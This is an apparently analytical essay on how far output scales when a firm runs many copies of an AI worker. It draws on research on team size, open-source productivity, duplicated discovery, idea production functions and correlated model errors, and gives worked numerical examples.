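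It is less clear whether copies should specialise. In Becker and Murphy's model, a larger team is worthwhile because people become better at a narrow task. If one copy already has every specialist's skills, it gains nothing from specialising and should do the whole job, unless somebody needs the job done sooner than one copy can finish it. Patel still expects copies to specialise, because he thinks complex skills take up a lot of a model's capacity. Easier communication would favour more specialisation in Becker and Murphy's model, but Dessein and Santos find in *The Demand for Coordination* that it often reduces specialisation. In their model, intensive communication goes well with giving each worker a broad range of tasks.

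Garicano's hierarchy could survive for a different reason. Copying rare knowledge costs little, but running a large model for every enquiry may be expensive. A company could therefore give routine enquiries to a small model and pass only the difficult ones to a larger model.

The greatest change may be in management. Patel imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Only the number of chips would limit how much the AI executive could oversee. In Lucas's model, copying the manager along with the staff and equipment removes the reason for diminishing returns. If managers cost little, a firm could also have each one oversee fewer workers, which speeds up decisions but adds layers of management. With 4,096 workers and a 10% loss at each layer, 73% of the top manager's intentions would reach the bottom if each manager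 oversees 16 workers, and 53% if each oversees four.

Patel thinks AI firms would largely avoid such losses, because copies would exchange their internal representations directly and would all pursue the company's interests. The second reason assumes that developers give the copies the right goals. He also expects a worse conflict of interest outside the firm, between an AI management that knows everything and shareholders who know almost nothing.

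### What copying leaves in place

Better communication does not remove the serial steps. The table below shows the maximum speed-up under Gunther's formula, with the best team size in brackets, if communication overhead falls by a factor of 100 or the serial share falls to a tenth.

| Serial share | c = 0.001 | c = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.0 (31 workers) | 17.8 (308 workers) |
| 0.5% | 14.9 (32 workers) | 88.5 (315 workers) |

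When 5% of the work is serial, cutting communication overhead by a factor of 100 only doubles the maximum speed-up. For a very large team to be worthwhile, the serial share must fall too.

Even if each copy works ten times as fast as the original worker, the test still takes a week, so one copy needs 2.9 weeks to develop the pump. The test is now 34% of the job, so adding copies can speed it up by at most a factor of 2.9. If the design fails and needs four more rounds of changes and tests, the job takes at least five weeks. With more rigs the company could test several designs at once, but this saves a round only if one of those designs already includes the change that the copies would have made after seeing the test result.

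Copies that work at the same time can also make changes that don't fit together. One might make the casing thinner while another raises the pressure inside it. Suppose any two changes have a 1% chance of conflicting. If each copy makes one change, 10 copies produce less than one conflict on average, 100 produce about 50, and 1,000 produce about 5,000. Instant file exchange helps the copies find conflicts sooner, but somebody still has to decide which design to keep.

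Computers give some reason to doubt that exact communication would solve this problem. The processors in Gunther's examples need no training and exchange data exactly, yet adding more of them can still reduce the total work they do. This is common when many processors change the same data, as in an online reservation system, because each needs the others' latest changes, but it does not happen when they search separate parts of a text. Copies writing a single program are more like the reservation system, while copies answering unrelated customer enquiries are more like the text search.

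Messages also take time to read. If each of 1,000 copies writes one page a day for all the others, every copy has to read 999 pages a day, and the company pays for 999,000 page readings. Doubling the number of copies roughly quadruples that total. Summaries reduce the reading, but whoever writes them has to guess what each recipient will need, so important details can get lost, much as they do between layers of managers. Patel suggests that compressing messages could sometimes help, because the sender has to work out what matters.

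The 30,000 copies of the chief executive would face the same problem. They would start with the same judgement, but each would then deal with different customers and products. Any two copies could make conflicting decisions, and there are about 450 million such pairs. Patel's solution is a central AI that learns from everything the copies see. He suggests that Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year on the computing power to run it.

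## Team and firm size in human research and software

Scientific teams have grown for decades, so their papers are one way to measure how output changes with team size. In 2007 Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi reported that the average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Even in mathematics, which needs little equipment, the share of papers with more than one author rose from 19% to 57%.

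Papers by teams also receive more citations. In science and engineering, two-author papers received 1.30 times as many citations as solo papers in the 1950s and 1.74 times as many in the 1990s. The 1990s ratio means 13% fewer citations per author. Author lists don't record how long anyone worked, so these figures don't measure output per hour. If each co-author worked as many hours as a solo author, the output elasticity was about 0.4 in the 1950s and 0.8 in the 1990s. If the two co-authors together worked only as many hours as a solo author, they got 74% more citations for the same work in the 1990s.

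A second author brings knowledge as well as time. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, point to Jones's work on the "burden of knowledge", the difficulty one person has in mastering all the specialised knowledge a project needs. A second copy of an AI worker has the same training as the first, so it adds time but no new specialised knowledge. The citation advantage of human pairs therefore probably overstates what a second copy would add.

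### Whether large teams do a different kind of science

Citations show how much attention a paper gets, but not what kind of advance it makes. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, tried to separate papers that develop earlier work from papers that displace it. They used an index based on what later papers cite:

disruption = (A − B)/(A + B + C)

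A is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, B the number that cite the new paper and at least one of its references, and C the number that cite at least one of its references but not the new paper. If A is 60 and B and C are each 20, the score is 0.4. A score of 1 means that later papers cite the new paper and never its references, and −1 means that they always cite it together with at least one of its references. Wu and colleagues' example of a developing paper reports an experiment that produced a Bose–Einstein condensate, an exotic state of matter, from sodium atoms. The experiment won a Nobel Prize, but later papers almost always cite the paper together with its predecessors.

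Wu and colleagues studied more than 50 million papers, patents and software products and found that disruption fell with each additional team member. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. Small teams also drew more on older and less popular work.

However, the length of a paper's reference list affects its score, and larger teams cite more references. With a longer list, a later paper that cites the team's paper is more likely to cite something on the list too, which moves it from group A to group B. A longer list also enlarges group C, which pulls the score towards zero. Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their lists were about as long as those of solo authors. Disruption then rose with team size instead of falling.

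They also devised a new measure, which compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the scores. Papers by solo authors averaged 0.19, and those by teams of ten or more averaged 0.25. They tested the measure on six lists of recognised breakthroughs, including Nobel Prize papers. Depending on the list, it ranked a breakthrough above an ordinary paper 94 to 98% of the time, compared with 26 to 79% for the original index.

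Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) argue in a reply, *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, that the new measure makes almost every important paper look disruptive. Suppose a new paper has 100 citations and one of its references has only 10. Even if every paper that cites the reference also cites the new paper, the pair scores (90 − 10)/100, or 0.8. Reference lists contain many little-cited papers, so the average tends to be high. The sodium experiment scores −0.55 on the original index and 0.61 on the new measure. The test on breakthroughs can't detect this problem, because it checks only whether a paper was important.

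The reply also shows that, among papers with equally long reference lists, teams are more likely than solo authors to write one of the 5% most strongly developing papers. This does not show whether teams write fewer disruptive papers, because large teams could produce more of both kinds.

*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), by Alexander Petersen and colleagues, reports that team size has a weak positive effect on the disruption index after adjusting for trends in citation. The difference between teams of 2 and 25 was only 0.09 standard deviations. The result also depends on how long researchers wait before counting citations. In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (2025), Lin, Li and Wu reproduced a positive effect with five years of citations but found a negative one with about ten years or more. They think small teams' work takes longer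 to attract attention.

Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, ran 320 versions of the analysis on the same set of papers, mostly from biology and medicine. In 69% of them, larger teams had significantly lower disruption. They then kept the 60 versions they considered most defensible, and 58 of these gave a significant negative effect, but it was tiny. On average, a seven-person team scored about 5% of a standard deviation below a two-person team, compared with a gap of 30% of a standard deviation between a typical author and one at the 90th percentile. Leibel and Bornmann took the index as valid, so they don't answer Huang and Xie's objection. Still, their results give little reason to group AI copies into small teams in the hope of more original work.

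### Open source software

Software projects keep a more direct record of output. In an open source project, anyone can propose changes to the program, and the project's archive stores each accepted change as a "commit". *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum* (Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi, 2014) found increasing returns in such projects. On average, doubling the number of active developers multiplied the number of commits by about 2.5. Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2016) found decreasing returns. Maillart and Sornette compare the two studies in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), but they also co-wrote the first.

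| | Sornette and colleagues | Scholtes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 164, with 5 to 1,678 contributors | 58 popular ones, each with more than 50 active developers |
| Who counts as a member | Anyone who made a commit in the same five days | Anyone who made a commit in the past 295 days |
| Output | Total commits in five days | Commits, and amount of code changed, per person in seven days |
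| Result when the group doubles | Total commits rise to 2.5 times | Commits per member fall by about 40%, so the total rises to 1.2 times |

One reason for the disagreement is project size. The 2016 study left out small projects, where the gains were largest. In the data that showed increasing returns, the effect faded in larger groups, and above 30 to 50 active developers, commits grew roughly in proportion to the number of developers or more slowly. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes another study of open source projects in which increasing returns weakened in teams of more than ten.

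The definition of a member matters at least as much. Suppose a project has 100 members. In a quiet week, 10 of them make two commits each, for a total of 20. In the week before a release, 20 of them make three each, for a total of 60. Anyone who counts only active members will see the team double and its output triple, although the team has not grown. The deadline led more members to contribute and made each of them work harder.

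Counting everyone from the past 295 days has the opposite problem, because it includes volunteers who have stopped contributing. In the 2016 study, doubling the team lowered commits per member by about 40% but commits per active developer by only 15%. Most of the decline therefore came from a smaller share of members being active in any week. A company would shut down idle copies, so the 15% drop is more relevant to AI workers. If that drop reflects the size of the whole team, a team whose members were all active would have an output elasticity of about 0.76. If it reflects only the number of people active at the time, the elasticity would be about 0.5. Both figures are rough, because team size explained only 16% of the variation in commits per active developer.

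Maillart and Sornette object to using averages because a few people make most of the commits. A larger group is more likely to include someone exceptionally productive, which can raise total output more than proportionally. This is one of two explanations that Sornette and colleagues give for increasing returns, and it would not apply to identical copies, since none would be much more productive than the others. Even for people, it cannot fully explain the increase. Based on the spread of individual contributions in the Apache web server project, doubling the number of developers should multiply commits by about 2.1, but the measured figure was 2.8.

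The other explanation is that one person's commit prompts others, as when a colleague notices a bug in it and fixes it. This could happen among copies too. It also makes commits an imperfect measure of output, since a mistake and its correction count as two. Sornette and colleagues also acknowledge that their projects are survivors from a much larger population, so projects that attracted developers and then failed are largely missing.

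Scholtes and colleagues looked for coordination overhead in records of who edited whose code. In projects where output per person fell most steeply as the team grew, the number of colleagues whose changes each developer had to build on also tended to grow fastest. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) treats this growing overhead as one cause of the decline. The pattern is only a correlation, but it fits Brooks's argument about communication. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* also cites evidence that projects are more productive when a few developers do most of the work and incorporate occasional contributions from the rest.

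### Hard projects attract large groups

Nobody assigned these scientists and programmers to large or small teams at random. A particle physics experiment needs a large team, while one person can write a review article. Large teams will look less productive than they are if harder projects attract more people, and more productive than they are if promising projects attract more people and money.

Wu and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing papers by the same scientist. After they also controlled for topic, nearly two-thirds of the relationship between team size and disruption remained. This comparison removes lasting differences between scientists, such as a preference for working alone. But the projects can still differ, because the same person may try a speculative idea with one colleague and join a team of 20 for a safer project.

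How research is funded may affect whether a team develops existing work more than the team's size does. Wu and colleagues found that, among papers that acknowledged support from several large government agencies, small teams were as inclined as large ones to develop existing work. Perhaps cautious reviewers choose safe proposals, or teams stick to the plan that won them the grant.

Comparisons between firms can mislead in a similar way. Suppose three research projects would each cost $50,000 a year and would lower the cost of making a pump by $8, $4 and $1. A firm that makes 10,000 pumps a year would save $80,000, $40,000 and $10,000, so it runs only the first project. A firm that makes 100,000 would save ten times as much from each, so it runs all three. The large firm cuts the cost of a pump by $13 for $150,000, or $4.33 for each $50,000 spent, compared with $8 at the small firm. Its research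 looks about half as productive, even though each project would lower the cost of a pump by the same amount at either firm.

A company that adds AI copies can likewise expect each new copy to do less valuable work than the one before, even if all the copies work equally well, because it will give the first copies its most valuable projects. The remedy is to find better projects rather than to reorganise the copies.

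### Human teams that use AI

AI could also change how many people work in a research team. *AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026) models a laboratory with one leader, whose capacity for judgement is fixed, and other members who carry out the work. In the model, AI increases the number of members by making research cheaper, so that the laboratory takes on more of it, but also reduces the number by doing tasks that people used to do.

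In his benchmark case, doubling the work raises the laboratory's output by about half, and AI does a task for a tenth of what a person costs. The laboratory would employ about 2.2 times as many members once AI does half the tasks and 6.4 times as many at 90%. The number falls once AI does more than about 93% of the tasks, and only the leader remains if AI does everything. These figures depend on the assumptions that wages stay fixed and that only the leader's judgement is in short supply.

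Fourie forecasts that team size in pure mathematics and theoretical computer science will peak in early 2027 if researchers adopt AI as soon as it is capable, or in mid-2028 if adoption takes time. If the share of work they hand to AI never exceeds some limit between 80 and 100%, he puts the chance of any peak at about half. AI had no detectable effect on the number of authors per paper through 2025, so the forecast rests on the model and its assumptions.

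### Teams of identical copies

Some of the reasons large human groups lose productivity have little to do with coordination. People may work less hard when others share the credit. Wu and colleagues suggest that large research teams avoid risky ideas because they need steady funding and have more reputation to lose. AI copies need not have careers or grants to protect, so there is less reason to expect these losses from them.

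Large human groups also have an advantage that copies would lack, because a new member may know a method that nobody else on the team has used. This advantage has limits even among people. Wu and colleagues found that unusual combinations of ideas from different journals became more common as teams grew to eight or ten members, then less common as teams grew further. They think such combinations are more likely when a few people have experience of both fields than when that experience is spread across many. A single copy with broad training might make those combinations alone.

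A company could avoid most coordination costs by splitting 1,000 copies into 500 pairs. But if all the pairs are looking for the same discovery, they may make it many times over.

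## Duplicated effort in research

Growth economists allow for repeated discoveries in the formula they use for technological progress. Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, modified Paul Romer's growth model because the evidence from industrialised countries contradicted a prediction of many such models, that more research effort would bring faster growth. Economists call the resulting formula the idea production function:

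dA/dt = θ × effort^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology and dA/dt is how fast it rises. Effort is the amount of research going on at one time, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, θ × effort^λ / A^β.

The exponent λ describes what happens when more people do research at the same time. If λ is below 1, they partly reduce each other's productivity, for instance by making the same discovery. The exponent β describes what happens as technology advances. If β is above zero, people find the easy ideas first, and each further 1% improvement takes more work. With λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, doubling the number of researchers overnight makes technology grow 1.7 times as fast. But once technology has doubled, any given number of researchers achieves only 19% of the growth rate it did before, and restoring that rate would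 take about nine times as many researchers.

Spreading research over more years reduces the λ penalty but not the β penalty. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) solves the formula and shows that A^β rises each year in proportion to effort^λ. At λ = 0.75, 100 researchers working for ten years raise A^β by 1.8 times as much as 1,000 researchers working for one year, for the same 1,000 researcher-years of work. A hundred copies, each working ten times as fast, would achieve the larger gain within a year, as long as their experiments kept up.

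### A search among 1,000 ideas

A simple search shows how duplication alone can push λ below 1. Imagine that there are 1,000 possible designs for a new pump seal, all equally easy to find. Each of the pump maker's copies finds one at random, without knowing what the others have found. The chance that 100 copies all miss a particular design is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%, so between them they find about 95 designs. In general,

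different designs found = 1,000 × (1 − 0.999^N)

| Copies (N) | Different designs found | Designs per copy | Output elasticity of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 394 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 2,000 | 865 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | nearly 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.0005 |

Here λ falls as the number of copies grows, though the idea production function treats it as a constant. An economist who watched the company go from 100 copies to 1,000 would see discoveries rise 6.6-fold and estimate λ at 0.82. From 1,000 copies to 10,000, discoveries would rise only 1.6-fold, and the estimate would be 0.20.

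The elasticity in the last column equals the share of the discovered designs that only one copy found. With 1,000 copies, 368 of the 632 designs (58%) have a single finder. If the company removed 1% of its copies at random, it would lose about 1% of those 368 designs and almost none of the others, because at least two copies found each of the others. This reasoning also works when some designs are much easier to find than others, so researchers could use it to estimate λ from records of who discovered what.

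Dividing the field among the copies delays the fall in λ. If the company could give each copy its own design to look for, 1,000 copies would find all 1,000 designs, and the elasticity would stay at 1 until the designs ran out. A rougher division barely helps. Ten teams of 100 copies, each team searching at random among its own 100 designs, find 634 designs in total, compared with 632 when 1,000 copies search the whole field once. Copies avoid more duplication when they know what the others have found. If 100 copies search ten times, listing their discoveries after each round and avoiding them from then on, they find about 900 designs.

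In real research, a company can assign different approaches but not ideas that nobody has had yet, and different approaches may still lead to the same idea. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that do research in parallel. In one test, the agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips. Agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles produced programs that took 1.9 to 27.5% less time to run than those of agents that explored independently, and 1.3 to 33.9% less than those of agents that shared experience without specialising. The larger maximum in the second comparison means that in at least one case, sharing alone did worse than independent exploration. Agents that read about the same early success may all start working on it.

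Sharing is also difficult between rivals. Companies in a patent race keep their work secret, and each has a reason to continue even if it knows others are trying the same thing. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy, an economist who reviews research on innovation, describes a study of what happened when the American patent office began publishing applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it granted a patent. The number of later applications that infringed on pending ones fell by only 5 to 15%.

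Duplicated effort depends as much on the number of ideas within reach as on the number of copies. A discovery can add new ideas, as when a new seal makes several new kinds of pump possible, each with its own design problems. If ideas and copies both grew tenfold, the overlap would stay the same. The numbers of ideas and human researchers may have grown together to some extent over decades, but a company that rents ten times as many computers this month will not have ten times as many ideas to work on.

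### Statistical estimates of λ

Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined published estimates of λ in a meta-regression, which relates each study's result to its methods. The average was about 0.2. At that value, ten times as many researchers would make discoveries only 1.6 times as fast, and 1,000 times as many would make them four times as fast.

Sequeira and Neves found some evidence of publication bias, and the estimates they averaged differ widely by method. Estimates tend to be higher in studies that measure research effort by labour, the measure closest to a count of copies. They also tend to be higher in studies that use instrumental variables, a technique for isolating changes in research effort that have an outside cause. Errors in measuring effort would explain the higher estimates from this technique, because such errors usually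 pull simpler estimates towards zero and the technique can correct for them.

Erdil and colleagues give reasons to expect such errors. Some studies measure research effort by the number of patents. If a change in the law leads companies to patent more of the same research, measured effort rises while progress does not, and the estimate of λ is very low. In computer chess, a study could count only the people working on the leading chess programs or everyone working on game-playing programs, and in a young field the narrow count can grow far faster than the broad one. Often no measure of effort explains progress significantly better than assuming that λ is zero. Erdil and colleagues take this as a sign that the measures are unreliable, since research effort presumably has some effect.

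Other commonly used values of λ are assumptions. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Nicholas Bloom and co-authors estimated β at 3.1 for the whole economy from 1930 to 2015, assuming that λ is 1. If λ is 0.75, another value they assumed, β is 2.4. The data cannot show which pair of values is right.

The reason is that research effort and technology have both grown at fairly steady rates. For the growth rate of technology, θ × effort^λ / A^β, to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast, so

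λ × growth rate of effort = β × growth rate of technology

Research effort grew by 4.3% a year over the period. If λ is 1 and β is 3.1, technology would improve by about 1.4% a year. Halving both exponents would give the same growth rate, so a long record of steady growth can be used to estimate the ratio λ/β, about 0.32 here, but not λ itself.

The table compares three pairs of exponents with that ratio. In each case, the number of researchers suddenly rises tenfold and then continues to grow at 4.3% a year.

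| λ | β | Immediate speed-up of progress | Technology after ten years, compared with no jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 10 times | 58% higher |
| 0.75 | 2.3 | 5.6 times | 42% higher |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 1.6 times | 8% higher |

With all three pairs, technology eventually reaches 2.1 times the level it would have had without the jump, but the time this takes differs. Copying AI researchers would cause a jump of this kind, so its effects in the first decade depend heavily on the exponent that steady growth leaves undetermined. Combining a λ of 0.2 from one set of studies with a β of 2.4 from another would also be a mistake, because their ratio is 0.08, about a quarter of what the growth record implies.

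Economists can in principle estimate the two exponents separately by using periods when research effort grew unevenly. Erdil and colleagues calculate that this takes at least four observations of technology, and more if the data contain random variation. The estimates also change substantially with the form that variation is assumed to take. Economists also have to infer the level of technology from other data. For example, two estimates of Chinese productivity growth after 1978 differ, at 3.6% a year and roughly zero, because they start from different figures for the country's output.

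### How often researchers make the same discovery

Records of duplicated work lead to a very different conclusion. Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins, and nearly all deposit their results in a shared database before publication. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used the database to find teams that had unknowingly worked on the same or closely related proteins. Clancy reports that 2.9% of proteins in their data for 1999 to 2017 had more than one independent discoverer. That means a λ of about 0.97 by the rule from the search example.

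Clancy's other sources mostly point to low rates too:

| Field | Evidence of simultaneous discovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and natural sciences, 1966 | Scientists who said someone had already beaten them to their current result | 1.2% |
| Evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | Lasting new technical terms that more than one paper introduced in the same year | 5.6% |
| American patents, about 1996–2012 | Formal disputes over who had invented something first | 0.02% |

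The 1966 figure covers projects that were still under way. Clancy reasons that if they were halfway through on average, about 2.5% would be scooped by the end. The figure for evolutionary medicine is probably too high, because one author may have used the same new term in two papers. Michaël Bikard instead looked for pairs of papers that other scientists regularly cite together. He found 10,927 such "twins" in a database of 29.3 million papers, but his method can only detect twins that are cited often enough, so his count is weak evidence about the overall rate.

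More people look for important discoveries than for minor ones. In structural biology, the most popular group of related proteins attracted nearly 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Papers on proteins with several discoverers received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. This matters for λ because losing an important discovery is worse than losing a minor one. But weighting each protein by those citations lowers the estimate of λ for structural biology only from 0.97 to 0.96.

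Even if scientists rarely overlap in practice, they might overlap often if they chose projects at random. They specialise, and they read journals and avoid questions that somebody has answered, since most of the credit goes to whoever is first. A better test of the search example would use people who cannot see each other's work.

Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, collected 1,368 ideas for new products and businesses from five groups of students. Each student typically submitted five ideas without seeing anybody else's. Other students then read overlapping lists and marked ideas that were essentially identical. When at least 70% of the readers had to agree before two ideas counted as the same, 87 to 96% of the ideas in each group were distinct. With a 50% threshold, 69 to 87% were distinct.

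Kornish and Ulrich used these figures to estimate how many ideas there were to find, with essentially the same formula as in the search example. They compared the method to catching fish and putting them back in the lake. If the same fish keep turning up, the lake can't hold many. At the 70% standard, they estimated about 1,100 possible ideas for classroom technology and 2,100 to 2,700 for each of the four broader topics. These estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the largest is roughly 1,500 to 4,800. Allowing for some ideas being more likely to come up than others raised the estimates only slightly.

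Modest overlap in a small group is compatible with severe duplication in a larger one. The 63 students in the classroom group submitted 311 ideas, of which 271 were distinct. With a pool of 1,100 ideas, ten times as many submissions, as from 630 students, would produce about 1,040 distinct ideas, or 3.8 times as many. Under the looser 50% standard, only 216 of the submitted ideas were distinct, which implies a pool of about 400, and ten times as many submissions would produce only 1.8 times as many distinct ideas.

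The amount of overlap also depends on what counts as the same idea. Two gadgets for carrying keys may differ enough to count as separate ideas but meet the same need. When Kornish and Ulrich grouped ideas by the need they met, the classroom students had found 99 of an estimated 116 needs. Raters tended to prefer ideas from larger clusters to the least similar ideas, perhaps because many people share the needs that the clustered ideas meet.

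### Why the two kinds of evidence disagree

Ten times as many researchers would make 1.6 times as many discoveries if λ is 0.2, and 9.3 times as many if it is 0.97. Part of the gap between these estimates may come from duplication that publications don't record, which a count of twin papers would miss. If five teams try the same material for a seal and it leaks every time, they may publish nothing, and a sixth team may then try it too. Researchers who learn halfway through a project that somebody has beaten them to it may also give up without publishing.

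Discoveries can also lose value without being duplicates. If the pump maker will manufacture only its best seal, a thousand different designs are not worth a thousand times as much as one. Kornish and Ulrich mention earlier work that models innovation as a series of random draws in which only the best ideas count. Suppose design quality follows an exponential distribution, in which most designs are poor and a few are very good. On average, the best of 100 designs will have 5.2 times the average quality, and the best of 1,000 will have 7.5 times. Producing ten times as many designs therefore improves the best one by only 44%, an elasticity of about 0.16, even though no two copies found the same design. The elasticity would be higher if outstanding designs were more common than this distribution implies.

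In that example, every tenfold increase in designs improves the best one by about the same amount. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a similar alternative for the whole economy, in which technological growth depends on the logarithm of research effort, so each tenfold increase in researchers adds the same number of percentage points to growth. Over a small range, this model is hard to tell apart from one with a constant λ, but their forecasts differ greatly when the number of researchers rises 1,000-fold.

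The statistical estimates also include problems other than repeated work. A growing research workforce may run short of laboratory equipment or draw in less able people. Copies would also run short of equipment, but the added copies would not be less able, so a λ of 0.2 may be too pessimistic for them. However, a λ of 0.97 describes specialised human scientists at their present numbers, and it would be too optimistic for a sudden thousandfold increase in the same fields.

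Separated groups do not always repeat each other's work. During the First World War, scientific journals took more than a year to reach enemy countries, and citations to the other side's papers fell by 85% relative to their earlier share. According to research that Clancy describes, scientists on the two sides drifted towards different topics. American and Soviet mathematicians also diverged during the Cold War. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer before learning that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. Groups of people with different teachers and early results develop different interests, but AI copies with the same training may not diverge as much.

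### What repetition is good for

Repeating research is sometimes useful because it can show whether the original result was right. Suppose a company tests 1,000 new seal designs. The 100 that work always pass, and a tenth of the other 900 pass by luck, so 190 designs pass but only 53% of them work. If a different team tests those 190 independently, with the same error rate, 109 pass and 92% of them work. The second team has discovered no new designs, but the company can now rely on the results.

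Repetition also reduces the risk of failure. If one team has a 40% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one team succeeds is 64% with two independent teams and 92% with five. The fifth team adds only 5 percentage points. That team would do more good on a problem that nobody else is working on, unless the shared problem is nearly eight times as valuable.

When the total budget is fixed, making several attempts as insurance against failure leaves less time for each. *Failing to Explore* (2026), a study of language models on interactive tasks, analyses when splitting the budget helps, assuming that the chance of success rises less than proportionally with the time spent. Under this assumption, several short attempts beat one long one only when success is unlikely. For example, if the chance of success is proportional to the square root of the time and a full-length attempt has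 a 30% chance, two half-length attempts have a 38% chance of at least one success. If the full-length attempt has a 90% chance, splitting it lowers the chance to 87%.

For most results in human science, little duplicated effort exists as insurance against a scientist dropping a project. Clancy estimates that if a scientist drops an ordinary project, somebody else has a 2 to 3% chance each year of publishing the same result, which leaves a 54 to 67% chance that nobody does so within 20 years. For an important idea, with a 10% chance each year, that figure falls to 12%. He thinks the discoveries most at risk are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people look for them. Extra copies of an AI worker would add most by working on such neglected questions, if anyone could tell in advance which ones were worth pursuing.

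Repeating work helps verify a result or insure against failure only if the attempts can fail independently. If every copy of an AI worker overlooks the same flaw in a seal, a second copy's test adds no protection, and five attempts may have little more chance of success than one.

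## Copies that make the same mistakes

Pooling several judgements improves accuracy because independent errors tend to cancel. Suppose the pump maker asks its AI copies how long a new seal will last, and each estimate is typically off by 10%. If the errors are independent, the average of 10 estimates is typically off by 3.2%, and the average of 1,000 by 0.3%.

But copies of one model have the same training. If their training data exaggerate how well a certain rubber resists heat, they will all expect the seal to last too long, and averaging cannot remove that error. Let ρ be the correlation between two copies' errors, and suppose it is the same for every pair. Then ρ is also the fraction of the error variance (the average squared error) that all the copies share. Averaging N estimates leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the rest by N, so the variance falls to ρ + (1 − ρ)/N of what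 it was for one copy. With independent copies it would fall to 1/N. Comparing the two gives

effective number of independent copies = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

| ρ | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

When ρ is 0.3, going from 10 copies to 1,000 costs 100 times as much but reduces the typical error only from 6.1% to 5.5%.

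The formula applies when copies answer the same question. If each copy replies to a different customer, shared errors don't lower the average quality of the replies, but they make the mistakes cluster. The company might get every reply about one product wrong, instead of making 10 scattered mistakes in every 1,000 replies.

### Majority votes

When an answer is either right or wrong, copies can vote on it. If each copy is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of 11 copies is right 92% of the time, and the majority of 101 is almost always right. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), voting works only if each voter does better than chance and the voters' errors are not highly correlated.

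Now suppose the copies share a wrong belief that affects 20 questions out of 100. Each copy is right 30% of the time on those 20 and 80% of the time on the other 80, so its overall accuracy is still 70%. A vote of 11 copies gets about 81 questions right, and a vote of 101 gets 80. The larger vote does slightly worse because a small vote is sometimes right by luck on the 20 affected questions. The larger vote also looks more convincing when it is wrong, since about 71 of the 101 copies agree on the wrong answer.

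*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result for questions with two possible answers. As the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the share of questions on which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. The effective number can therefore be misleading for votes. If copies are right 85% of the time on half the questions and 55% on the other half, their errors have a correlation of about 0.11, because they all do worse on the harder half. By the formula, they never count as more than about nine independent copies. Yet a vote of 1,001 copies would get nearly every question right, because each copy is more likely to be right than wrong on all of them. Questions that are harder for every copy take more votes to get right, but they don't limit the vote's accuracy unless the copies tend to believe the wrong answer.

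### How often models agree on a wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often pairs of models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, where 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions, this happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% if the models had picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different developers and had different architectures.

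Random choice is a low standard, though, because people who write tests try to make the wrong options tempting. Human test-takers would probably also agree on wrong answers more often than chance. Sometimes models agree because the test itself is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 models gave the same answer, and the paper attributes such agreement to flaws in the test.

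Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for accuracy, since two good models agree often just by being right:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree, so a score of 0 means that two models agree no more often than independent ones would. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

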